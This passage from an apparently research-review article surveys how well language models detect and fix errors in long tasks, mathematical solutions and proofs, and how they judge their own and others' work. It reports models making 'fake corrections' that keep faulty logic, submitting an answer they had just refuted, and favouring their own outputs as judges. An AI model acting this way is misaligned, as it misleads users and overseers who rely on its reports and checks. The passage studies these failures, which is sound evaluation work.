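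This removes self-conditioning but also any chance of recovery. Once the model makes a wrong move, the next call starts from the wrong position, with no record of how it arose. Pushkin and Abbé found that most moves had error rates near zero, but a few had error rates above 50% with OpenAI's o4-mini from n = 12 and with GPT-5.2 at n = 15. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, o4-mini's error rate did not exceed 8% on any move with up to 12 discs, although the 12-disc version takes 4,095 moves.

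Voting on each move works for the Tower of Hanoi but fails on the hard moves of Checkers Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé kept collecting votes until one move led by three votes. If only two moves compete, this rule cubes the odds of choosing the right one. For a model that is right 92% of the time, the odds rise from 11.5 to 1 to about 1,500 to 1. For a model that is right 40% of the time, the odds start at 2 to 3, so voting lowers its chance of choosing the right move to 23%.

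The paper's alternative, LEAD, also begins by asking the model for the next move several times, and accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, starting from both the current position and the one before it. LEAD discards predictions that contradict moves already made, then takes votes from the rest until one move leads by three. The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle, in percent.

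| Model and pieces of each colour | Moves | One answer per move | Voting on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2, 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

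With voting, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 255 moves but solved the one with 288 moves 96% of the time. Success depended on whether the puzzle contained a position that the model reliably got wrong. If errors had only accumulated with length, the longer puzzle would have been harder. The hard positions differed between models, so another model might get past a position where the first one gets stuck.

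Looking ahead slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy on easy moves but raised it on the hardest ones. GPT-5.2's accuracy depended heavily on the starting point. If its first predicted move was right, the following ones usually were too, including some that it got wrong when it had to predict them first. This resembles self-conditioning in reverse, in which a correct history makes further correct steps more likely.

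LEAD uses disagreement between votes to find the hard moves and never has the model check whether a move is right, so it would still accept an error that the model makes every time. With 13 pieces of each colour, it starts with 13 votes. If the model made the same wrong move 95% of the time, all 13 votes would agree on it about half the time. With 14 pieces of each colour, plain voting solved the puzzle every time for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, whereas LEAD solved it 84% of the time.

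### Losing count

A model can also carry out every step correctly and still get the wrong result if it started from a wrong value. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated this kind of failure from local mistakes. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record it wrote the number of records so far, a code in capitals and the sum of two numbers, and it had to flag any code it had seen before. Its earlier answers stayed in its context throughout.

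The model never lost count in 20 runs totalling 8,000 steps. It made local mistakes, such as a wrong sum, at a fairly steady rate of about 0.4% per step. It got worse at recognising repeated codes as the runs went on. Its chance of making a first error at this rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because it began to flag new codes as repeats.

When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, but local mistakes did not clearly become more common. After losing count, the model seldom recovered. In a repeat of the experiment on a second machine, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong count.

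Serval also tested recovery directly by adding 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs without help, the model's count was still exactly 10 too high after another 16 to 20 steps. When each new record came with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

After the altered answer, each new count was one more than the last, as the rules required. Checking whether each line follows from the one before would catch the alteration but none of the wrong counts after it. Finding those would require recounting the records or using the true count from another source, as Serval's reminders did.

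A single reminder was much less dependable. With irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in 15 of the 20 runs in this part of the study, and received one reminder at the step after the error. In five of those runs it never returned to the true count, in four it recovered and stayed right, and in another four it recovered for a while and then lost count again. When the model received the reminder at every step, it made no counting errors, even with the irrelevant text.

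Adding one is far simpler than most steps in mathematics, and the instructions led the model to continue from its previous count. Serval warns against applying the result to other arithmetic and notes that a model with reasoning turned on might behave differently.

### Checking after the first answer

Reasoning models often make several attempts at the answer within one mathematical solution, so researchers can count how often later checking changes it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *First Try Matters* for eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 solutions from each model on five problem sets. Another language model marked every line that stated a possible answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. Kang and colleagues use "reflection" only for what comes after the first such line, which is narrower than the meaning used so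 far.

More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of each model's output but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 90% figure does not by itself show that the checks failed, because a check should confirm a right answer. The 2% is a share of all reflections, including the many that followed a right answer and had nothing to fix. Judging recovery requires comparing the number of repairs with the number of wrong answers.

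An early-stopping experiment by Kang and colleagues allows a rough comparison of a model's accuracy at its first answer and after further reasoning. They trained a small model to detect the first stated answer and cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning there. Average accuracy was 80.9% with the cutoff and 84.7% without it, so the extra reasoning cut the error rate by about a fifth. The reduction was more than half on MATH-500, the easiest problem set, where accuracy rose from 94.4% to 97.4%, but only about a sixth on the 2025 AIME problems, where it rose from 65.0% to 70.8%. These reductions may be too high, because the detector could sometimes have cut the reasoning off before the model gave a real answer.

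Reflection may help more during training than when a model is solving a problem. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions with either few or many reflections, keeping the total amount of text equal. Training on many reflections raised accuracy by about 4 points compared with training on few, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. Adding more examples of wrong answers being corrected did not make the models better at correcting theirs. In two other models, reinforcement learning improved first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points but increased the gain from later reflection by at most 0.3 points.

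Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought*, classified the steps of DeepSeek-R1's solutions by type and compared the answers before and after the final round of checking. The checks corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers, all by fixing the formatting. Another reasoning model, QwQ, corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong. Most of the checks largely repeated the earlier reasoning.

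The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the text off after the wrong answer and prompted the model, with instructions and examples, to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change its approach. This corrected 43 of the 62 answers. But they selected only cases with wrong answers, so the test can't show how often the same prompt would make a right answer wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 87% of the AIME problems in the study. At that accuracy, a prompt that corrected 69% of wrong answers would lower the score if it also changed more than about 10% of right answers to wrong ones. The experiment also had no comparison in which the models tried again from the same point without the prompt.

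Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), reached a harsher conclusion about later attempts. They compared the first complete solution in a chain of reasoning with the model's later alternatives. Excluding cases in which both were right, they report that a wrong first solution was followed by a right one in 0.9% to 7.1% of cases, depending on the model and the problem set, and a right first solution was followed by a wrong one in 13.0% to 21.2%.

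The rest, between 75% and 83%, were wrong both times. Jiang and colleagues describe this as the chance that later solutions fail to repair a wrong first one, but the percentages are of all cases, including those that started right. When the first solution was wrong, the chance of a repair works out at about 1% to 8%, which is lower than that description implies.

These results are hard to reconcile with the gains in *First Try Matters*. Both groups tested Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME. Kang and colleagues found that continuing past the first answer raised the model's accuracy by 5.8 points, but Jiang and colleagues found that later solutions went from right to wrong about three times as often as from wrong to right. Part of the disagreement may come from what each group counted. A model can write a wrong alternative solution and still submit its first answer, so a worse later attempt doesn't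 always make the final answer wrong. The early-stopping comparison measures the accuracy of the final answer directly, so it is the better guide to whether to let the model continue.

### Corrections before the first answer

All three comparisons start from an answer or a complete solution, so they miss corrections made before that point. If a model writes that 7 × 8 is 54, corrects itself to 56 and then reaches the right answer, they count this as a correct first try. In Kang and colleagues' data, between 52% and 83% of the text came before the first stated answer, so many corrections could have gone uncounted.

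Models do sometimes correct their own errors. Chen, Wu and colleagues describe a geometry problem that gave the area of part of a triangle as 288. DeepSeek-R1 took coordinates from the code for the accompanying drawing and calculated that the whole triangle had an area of only 81. It noticed the contradiction, worked out that the coordinates were only for drawing, and started again. The researchers call this kind of correction uncommon, because the model more often restarted without working out what had gone wrong.

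The error counts in *FoE* also suggest that models often recover from mistakes in their first solution. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to mark errors in Qwen3-8B's solutions and to judge which earlier error had caused each later one. They called each original error, together with the errors that followed from it, a "tree". First solutions to the 2025 AIME problems averaged 6.9 trees with about 7.1 errors each, or nearly 50 errors per solution, compared with about 22 for MATH-500.

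In Kang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B's first answers were right 65% of the time on the 2025 AIME and 94% on MATH-500. It could hardly have solved any of these problems if every one of the errors described above had ruined the answer. Either the model repaired or abandoned many of the errors, or many were harmless or mislabelled. Either way, the assumption that one error ruins a solution is much too strict for mathematical reasoning in which a model can try an idea and drop it.

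Jiang and colleagues also tested recovery at different points in the reasoning. They inserted prompts indicating that the early part of Qwen3-8B's text contained an error. When the prompt came during the first solution, the model found and fixed the error 67.1% of the time. In another 32.4% of cases, it made what the researchers call a "fake correction", changing the wording but keeping the same faulty logic. When the prompt came during later solutions, 64.2% of responses were fake corrections and 31.1% were refusals, which leaves under 5% for real corrections.

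By then the model had written much more that depended on the error, so the decline may be due as much to distance from the mistake as to the start of a new solution. The prompt also told the model that something was wrong, so 67.1% probably overstates how often it recovers when it has to notice the error itself.

When the researchers corrected an error caused by an earlier one, the earlier error kept causing new ones. Correcting the original error greatly slowed the spread, even after it had caused others. A model checking its work therefore has to trace a suspicious result back to its source, as DeepSeek-R1 did with the drawing coordinates.

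Kang and colleagues' training results don't show how much checking before the first answer contributes. Their models may have produced better first answers because they had learned to check their work along the way, though the amount of text before the first answer stayed about the same, which is some reason to doubt this explanation. Kang and colleagues suggest instead that the models benefited from seeing more ways to solve each problem. None of these studies counted how often models correct themselves, without prompting, before they first state an answer.

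### Refuting an answer and submitting it anyway

Even a successful check may leave the final answer unchanged. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026), a small workshop study, describes a clear case. Three open reasoning models, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning-14B, each attempted 15 competition problems once, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Of the 45 attempts, 11 were correct.

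The classification of failures is based on a sample of 11 errors. Since 34 attempts were wrong, these are probably problems rather than single attempts. In eight of the 11, the models ran out of tokens, and the program took an unfinished calculation as the answer. In two, the models completed their reasoning but shared an invalid step, and on one of these problems all three answered 196 when the right answer was 756. Rathva's abstract gives 95% confidence intervals of 48% to 91% for the first group's share of errors and 2% to 52% for the second's, so the proportions are very uncertain. The tight token limit also makes unfinished reasoning more common than in ordinary use.

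The models also checked one another's solutions 90 times, and none of these checks corrected a wrong answer. On one problem, all three models correctly answered 116 but rejected that answer when checking one another's solutions. In another check, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B invented a different problem and checked the solution against it. A majority vote across the three models fixed no errors and turned one right answer into a wrong one.

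In a separate run on one problem, with the limit raised to 8,192 tokens, QwQ-32B proposed n = 34, tested it and correctly showed that it did not work. It then submitted 34 anyway, with 505 tokens left. The right answer was 797. With the same limit, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B rejected its own candidate after its check failed.

One run can't show how often this happens, but the fake corrections in *FoE*, a similar failure, were common. A user who sees only the final answer can't tell that the model had found the error. A program that also reads the reasoning could at least flag an answer that the model has just refuted.

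## Can a model find the flaw in a complete proof?

A proof is an argument that a statement must be true, so the reasoning is itself the answer. One invalid step makes the proof invalid, even if the statement is true and every other step is sound.

A careless proof that a whole number n is even whenever n² is even might go like this: an even n equals 2k for some whole number k, so n² = 4k², which is even, and therefore n is even whenever n² is. The statement is true and the algebra is correct, so a checker that only redoes the algebra finds nothing wrong. But the argument only shows that even numbers have even squares, which is the reverse of the claim. The same reasoning would "prove" that n is divisible by 12 whenever n² is, because (12k)² = 144k² is a multiple of 12. That is false for n = 6, since 36 is divisible by 12 but 6 is not.

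Some simpler checks also don't work on proofs. A program can't take a majority vote by matching proofs, because two correct proofs of the same statement rarely have the same wording. Solving the problem again and comparing answers doesn't help either, because every attempt ends with the conclusion stated in the question. A checker therefore has to judge the reasoning itself, and its false acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong proofs it accepts.

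### Right answers with broken reasoning

Ordinary mathematics problems can pose the same difficulty when a solution reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. To test this, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took correct solutions to school and competition problems and damaged the reasoning in 1,001 of them without changing the final answer. In some they deleted an essential step or shuffled the steps. In others they removed a fact from the question, so that the solution relied on a number the question no longer gave. For the rest, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote circular solutions that asserted the answer in impressive language.

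Nine reasoning models graded each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. The instructions gave six graded examples, including a shuffled solution that earned 1 and a solution with invented facts that earned 0. The models graded work by people and by other models, so this was not self-verification.

All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, and they gave full marks to between 90.5% and 96.6% of the undamaged solutions. When both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, no model gave full marks to more than 2.6% of solutions. The rates were much higher when the reasoning was flawed but the answer was right. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, gave full marks to 74.8% of these solutions. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5, both from 2025, gave full marks to 46.3% and 48.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, both from 2026, gave full marks to 21.1% and 16.6%. A false acceptance rate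 measured only on wrong final answers would therefore badly understate how often these models accept bad reasoning.

DeepSeek R1's grading of one solution shows how this can happen. In the problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. The damaged solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the answer as 25 without mentioning the 15 miles. DeepSeek R1 identified the gap but assumed that the student had subtracted 15 "internally", and called the omission minor.

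Some of the flaws are debatable. In one problem, a boy has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The circular solution cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but it also states that 20 is the only number that adds up to 60 with its double. GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, gave the solution full marks because it accepted that statement as an adequate argument. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure, but a lenient teacher might also accept the solution, since substituting 20 into the conditions confirms the answer. Deleted steps raise a similar question about how much a solution may leave out, and all the models did poorly on them.

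### How much the right answer matters

Sun and colleagues suspected that models were more likely to accept a flawed solution if they could reach its final answer themselves. To test this, they took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted, added one to the final answer, and left the rest of the text alone. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict least often, in 50.5% of cases, while Qwen3-235B did so in 87.3%. Replacing only the model's internal representation of the answer had a similar effect, so the correct answer had contributed to the original approvals.

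The experiment shows less clearly whether the models would otherwise have found the original flaw. Changing the answer adds a second flaw, because the last line no longer follows from the working. A model could reject the altered solution for that reason and still overlook the missing or circular step.

The researchers also tested 195 American adults, each of whom solved three problems and graded nine solutions. People solved 80.8% of the problems, gave full marks to 83.1% of the sound solutions, and wrongly gave full marks to 25.5% of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer. On solutions with a missing step, they did little better than guessing. They spent less time grading than solving, whereas the models wrote more when grading the flawed solutions than when solving the problems.

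Sun and colleagues emphasise the gap between solving and grading, which was 6.3 percentage points for people and much larger for the models. This gap is a poor way to compare graders, because a better solver can have a larger gap even if it grades just as well. Claude Fable 5's gap was at least 11 points, yet it and Gemini 3.1 Pro both caught more of the flawed solutions than people did. People also had an easier test, with only grade-school problems, while the models' scores include competition problems, on which the models did worse. The results support the claim that people were better graders than most of these models, but not that they were better than the best ones.

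### What a balanced F1 of 65.1 means

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge full proofs in university-level mathematics. Several models wrote proofs for problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams and similar sources. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics read 888 of these proofs in full and separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from slips that a small correction would fix. In July 2026, eleven models judged the same proofs, giving both a verdict and reasons.

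The main score is balanced F1, which *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) also uses. It combines the true acceptance rate T with the share of wrong proofs that the checker rejects, 1 − F, by taking their harmonic mean:

balanced F1 = 2T(1 − F) / (T + 1 − F).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A checker that accepts every proof has T = 100% but rejects no wrong proofs, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50. A checker that tosses a coin scores 50.

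Kong and colleagues calculated the score in two ways. One counts only the verdict. The stricter version also requires the model's reasons to agree with the experts' analysis, as judged by another language model, so a model gets no credit for rejecting a wrong proof for a bad reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 65.1, the best score, is from this stricter version. It shouldn't be compared with the coin's 50, which counts only verdicts. The table shows both scores for seven of the models, with T and F calculated from the verdicts alone.

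| Model, July 2026 | Right proofs accepted (T) | Wrong proofs accepted (F) | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 33.1% | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 35.0% | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 44.8% | 68.9 | 58.5 |
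| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

All eleven models accepted wrong proofs more often than they rejected correct ones. The two rates were nearly equal for GPT-5.2, which accepted 35.0% of wrong proofs and rejected 33.1% of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62.1% of wrong proofs and rejected 3.6% of correct ones. If half the proofs in a batch were correct, about 75% of those GPT-5.5 accepted would be correct, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8.

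The pattern isn't universal. On a subset of 91 proofs of doctoral-level problems, GPT-5.5 rejected about 47% of the correct proofs and accepted at most 36% of the incorrect ones. It was often too strict on the full set as well. The researchers examined 95 correct proofs that it had rejected and concluded that in 94 cases it had been too strict, treating conventional omissions or harmless notation choices as real errors.

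GPT-5.5 also accepted 112 wrong proofs in this analysis. Of these, 74 contained reasoning errors, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim, and 25 had structural faults, such as an unfinished argument. Kong and colleagues conclude that models struggle with flaws that require checking the whole argument. They may be right, but these errors could also make up most of the 112 because they were common among all the wrong proofs.

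The F values are probably higher than for an ordinary batch of proofs. To assemble the set, the researchers had the model Intern-S2-Preview-35B check each candidate proof several times and kept those on which its verdicts tended to disagree. This removed many proofs that were obviously right or wrong.

### Good provers and good checkers

Skill at writing proofs was an unreliable guide to skill at checking them. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 59.0% of the undergraduate problems, second only to GPT-5.5 with 64.5%, but it was among the most lenient judges. (An automatic verifier that Kong and colleagues had trained on expert labels scored these proofs, so the percentages depend on its accuracy.)

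The researchers compared how well eleven models wrote and judged proofs on 31 doctoral-level problems. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Models that ranked higher as provers tended to rank higher at rejecting wrong proofs for the right reasons (0.78) but lower at accepting correct ones (−0.49). Better provers therefore tended to be stricter judges of all proofs. The models' ranking as provers had a correlation of only 0.21 with their ranking by balanced F1, which could easily be chance with eleven models.

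GPT-5.5 also made different kinds of errors when writing proofs than when checking them. The most common cause of its failed proofs was a wrong strategy or a misreading of the problem, which accounted for 41 of 94 failures. It made only two structural errors in its own failed proofs but overlooked 25 in the proofs it judged, so avoiding such errors is evidently a different skill from noticing them.

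Some of the models may have judged their own proofs among the 888, but the published scores don't separate those from proofs by other models. The 65.1 is therefore a score for judging model-written proofs in general, and a model's score on its own proofs could be higher or lower.

### Olympiad proofs and partial credit

Human markers at mathematical olympiads usually grade a proof from 0 to 7 rather than just passing or failing it. A proof with a small gap may lose one point, while one with a broken central idea loses nearly all of them. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models can grade proofs this way.

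The researchers started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and planted errors by hand to produce 48 solutions. The most common errors were logical gaps and misapplied theorems. Two experts graded every solution. Twenty models then graded them with a correct solution and a marking scheme to consult, and most of the models also graded them with only the problem and the attempt. None of the models had written these attempts.

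Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement between graders, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and about 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts sixteen times as much as a one-point difference. The two experts' kappa with each other was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with the experts, even when given the correct solution and marking scheme. Without the solution and scheme, the highest kappa was 0.53.

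Ospanov and colleagues measured grades, so their results don't give a false acceptance rate, but the average error shows which models graded too generously. With the correct solution and marking scheme available, GPT-4o gave an average of 3.1 points too many out of 7, Kimi-K2.5 1.9, Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 and GPT-5 1.0. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the highest agreement with the experts on a single attempt (0.63), graded 0.6 points too low on average.

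Removing the reference material made some models much harsher. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 2.1 points too generous to 2.5 points too harsh. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also went from too generous to slightly too harsh. One possible reason is that the flawed solutions were edited copies of the correct one, so a model given both might be more lenient because they looked alike, much as a right answer made Sun and colleagues' models more lenient. The finding that models are too lenient with bad proofs therefore depends partly on what material they are given.

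Grading each proof sixteen times and taking the most common grade improved agreement with the experts by only about 5%, in relative terms, over a single grade. The temperature was set low, so the sixteen grades could not vary much. A more elaborate method made the model argue for each of the eight possible grades and then judge which argument was fairest, spending more effort on close cases. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.46 to 0.63 but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 0.66. The method needs a correct solution, so it can't help a model check a proof of something new.

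To produce more test cases, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write adversarial proofs, which are false proofs designed to look convincing. The model received a correct solution and a target grade, planted errors to match the grade, then criticised and revised its own work. Experts audited 50 of these proofs, and their grades were within one point of the target 83% of the time. The model assessed its own text fairly well, but it knew which errors it had planted. The researchers did not use Claude Opus 4.6 as a grader because earlier work found that models favour their own output.

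On the USAMO problems, models agreed slightly more (by 0.07 on average) with the target grades for these adversarial proofs than with the experts' grades for the hand-made ones. So the proofs written by a model were no harder to grade than those with errors planted by people.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A checker that reports only whether a solution is right gives the solver little help in fixing it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, split self-correction into two tasks, finding the mistake and repairing the answer. Google's PaLM 2 wrote 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple problems such as sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, and arithmetic. In one solution, the model left out "hypochlorite" while sorting four words. People without special training agreed almost perfectly about where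 the first mistake was.

Five models had to name the first wrong step in a solution or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best and was right 52.9% of the time. Only PaLM 2 judged its own solutions. It scored 17.1% when it read the whole solution at once and 24.7% when it reasoned about each step separately. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was, it could usually correct the answer and rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. In 2023, finding the error appeared to be harder than fixing it.

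Checking each step separately gives a checker more chances to reject a correct solution. If it has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to each sound step, it will raise at least one false alarm in 46% of solutions with twelve sound steps. In tests by Tyen and colleagues, methods that used more questions per solution found more mistakes but also wrongly flagged more solutions that had none.

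By July 2026, models could detect errors in much harder material, but they were still worse at identifying what the error was. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the wrong university-level proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*, but its reasons matched the experts' for only 55.1% of all the wrong proofs. So about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on the wrong objection. A solver that revised its proof to address such an objection might change a sound step and leave the flawed one in place.

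Repair also looks less dependable than it did in 2023. Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B seldom fixed an early error once it had moved on to later solutions, even when a prompt pointed to the error. An error can spread through many more steps in a long proof than in a list of four words.

Telling a model what kind of error to look for appears to help less than telling it where the error is. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 200 proof problems to reasoning models of DeepSeek-R1's generation, and some solved fewer than 20%. The researchers sorted the failures into ten types. Steps that were wrong or lacked rigour were prominent, and the models also invented claims and left arguments incomplete. The researchers prompted the models to reflect on specific types of failure in their own proofs, but this was not enough to overcome the problems. They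 concluded that models would need specialist knowledge and formal proof checking.

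## Does a model judge its own work more leniently than another's?

Most of the models that graded proofs were judging someone else's work. When a model checks its own, whatever caused the error may also keep it from detecting the error. In Jin and colleagues' audit on medical images, all six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves.

There are at least four possible reasons why a model might accept its own wrong answer. It may lack the knowledge to see that the answer is wrong. It may prefer text that resembles its own. Seeing any answer, whoever wrote it, may pull its judgment towards agreement, an effect called anchoring. Or the model may be able to correct the error but not begin to do so. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model that has just given a wrong answer.

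| Explanation | Same error in another model's words | Question asked afresh, answer hidden | Prompt to start a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Accepts it | Wrong again | No help |
| Preference for familiar text | More likely to reject it | Can be right | Little help |
| Anchoring | Accepts it | Can be right | Little help |
| Correction never starts | Rejects it if a user presents it | Can be right | Helps |

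### How a fair judge can look biased

A model can seem to favour its own answers when it simply lacks the knowledge to see that they are wrong. Suppose models A and B each get 40 of 100 questions wrong, and 10 of those questions are the same. A ignores who wrote an answer, and accepts 80% of wrong answers to questions it can't solve and 10% of wrong answers to questions it can. A then accepts 32 of its own 40 wrong answers, or 80%, but only 11 of B's 40, or about 28%. It seems nearly three times as lenient towards itself, but only because all its own errors are on questions it can't solve.

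In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge outputs against requirements that a program can test, such as whether a reply avoids commas or code passes a certain test. For each judge, they divided the share of its own failed outputs that it wrongly passed by the average share for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

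On the programming problems, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for gpt-oss-120b and 1.7 to 1.8 for two Claude 4.5 models. Several other judges had ratios close to 1, and Qwen3-235B's was 0.83. On the instruction-following tasks, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

GPT-5 could have a ratio of 20 and still reject most of its own failures. Its verdicts on code were 97% accurate overall, so it presumably passed very few of other models' failures, and even a modest rate for its own would be many times higher. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the judge. But GPT-5 in particular can misunderstand a problem of ordinary difficulty, and a model that misreads a specification when writing code will probably misread it again when judging.

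*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. It takes questions that the judge fails and compares the judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples from earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. Missing knowledge therefore seems to explain many apparent cases of self-preference, but not all.

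### Checkers from the same family and from others

Lu and colleagues compared self-checks with checks by related and unrelated models. Their nine task sets covered mathematics, logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, science, social science and everyday knowledge. They tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Of these, 21 were post-trained, meaning developers had trained them further to be useful to users, and 16 were base models without that training. Their description of the setup mentions only 33 models because it omits four base versions of Llama 3 that appear in the full list. The main comparisons use the 21 post-trained models.

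Each checker received a question and an answer, with instructions to act as a teacher evaluating a student. It reasoned about the answer before giving a verdict, and the prompt did not indicate when the answer was its own. Verifier gain, the improvement from keeping only accepted answers, was smallest when models checked themselves, slightly larger when they checked other models from the same family, and largest when they checked models from different families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from different families.

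The study counts its "DeepSeek" models as a separate family from Qwen, although they are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. If checkers are more lenient toward related models, this overlap would tend to shrink the measured advantage of checking across families.

Verifier gain also depends on the solver's accuracy. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones adds about 6 points to a solver that is right 90% of the time, but 27 points to one that is right 40% of the time. Even without any bias, a strong model would therefore show a smaller gain when checking itself than when checking solvers from other families, which include small, weak models. False acceptance rates are better evidence of leniency, but missing knowledge could raise those too, as it did for model A.

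To test whether similarity between models matters, Lu and colleagues converted the solutions of twelve models into lists of numbers representing their content and compared them for each pair. The more similar the solver and checker were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. For pairs from different families, verifier gain also fell as similarity increased. They repeated the analysis using the probability that the checker assigned to the solver's text, a rough measure of how familiar the text is to the checker. False acceptance again rose with familiarity, although within families verifier gain rose very slightly instead of falling.

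Models that write similar solutions probably also make similar mistakes, so a preference for familiar text and shared gaps in knowledge could explain the correlation equally well. A researcher could separate the two explanations by rewriting the same wrong solution in different styles and seeing whether the checker's verdict changes.

Lu and colleagues propose another explanation for why self-checks added almost nothing for the reasoning families. These models may already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. The reflective phrases in 96% of Qwen3's outputs suggest that it does this.

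Checking for errors while solving could raise a model's false acceptance rate on its own answers without making it more lenient. Suppose a model can recognise three-quarters of its errors whenever it checks for them. If it checks only after answering, it accepts 25% of its wrong answers. If it has already found and fixed the recognisable errors while solving, it can't recognise any that remain, so a second check accepts every remaining wrong answer. The false acceptance rate rises from 25% to 100%, even though the final answers are better. The same model could still catch another model's mistakes.

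The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Post-training raised the solving accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35.4% on average, and also made them accept their own wrong answers more often. But the reasoning model families differ from the older ones in accuracy and training as well as in how often they reflect. A more direct test would turn reflection on and off in the same model and measure how much a second check adds in each case.

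Across all the pairings, checks also helped more on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on remembered facts. Self-checks added little on any of the nine task sets. But an unrelated checker isn't always better. In Jain's AIME test, a weaker outside model seemed to choose worse than the solver itself.

### Familiar text and labels of authorship

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested for self-preference by having eight models rank one another's medical answers along with their own. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Every model favoured its own answers, including the models whose answers the panel ranked among the weakest.

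Comparing how different judges ranked the same answer rules out better quality as the reason judges ranked their own answers higher. It doesn't show that the judges preferred their own style. A model's medical answer also contains claims the model treats as true, so the model may rank that answer highly because it agrees with the content.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in style by having models choose sentences instead of writing them. They gave ten models a list of 200 sentences describing possible elements of a story, and each model chose the 20 it found most useful, repeating the task 30 times. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

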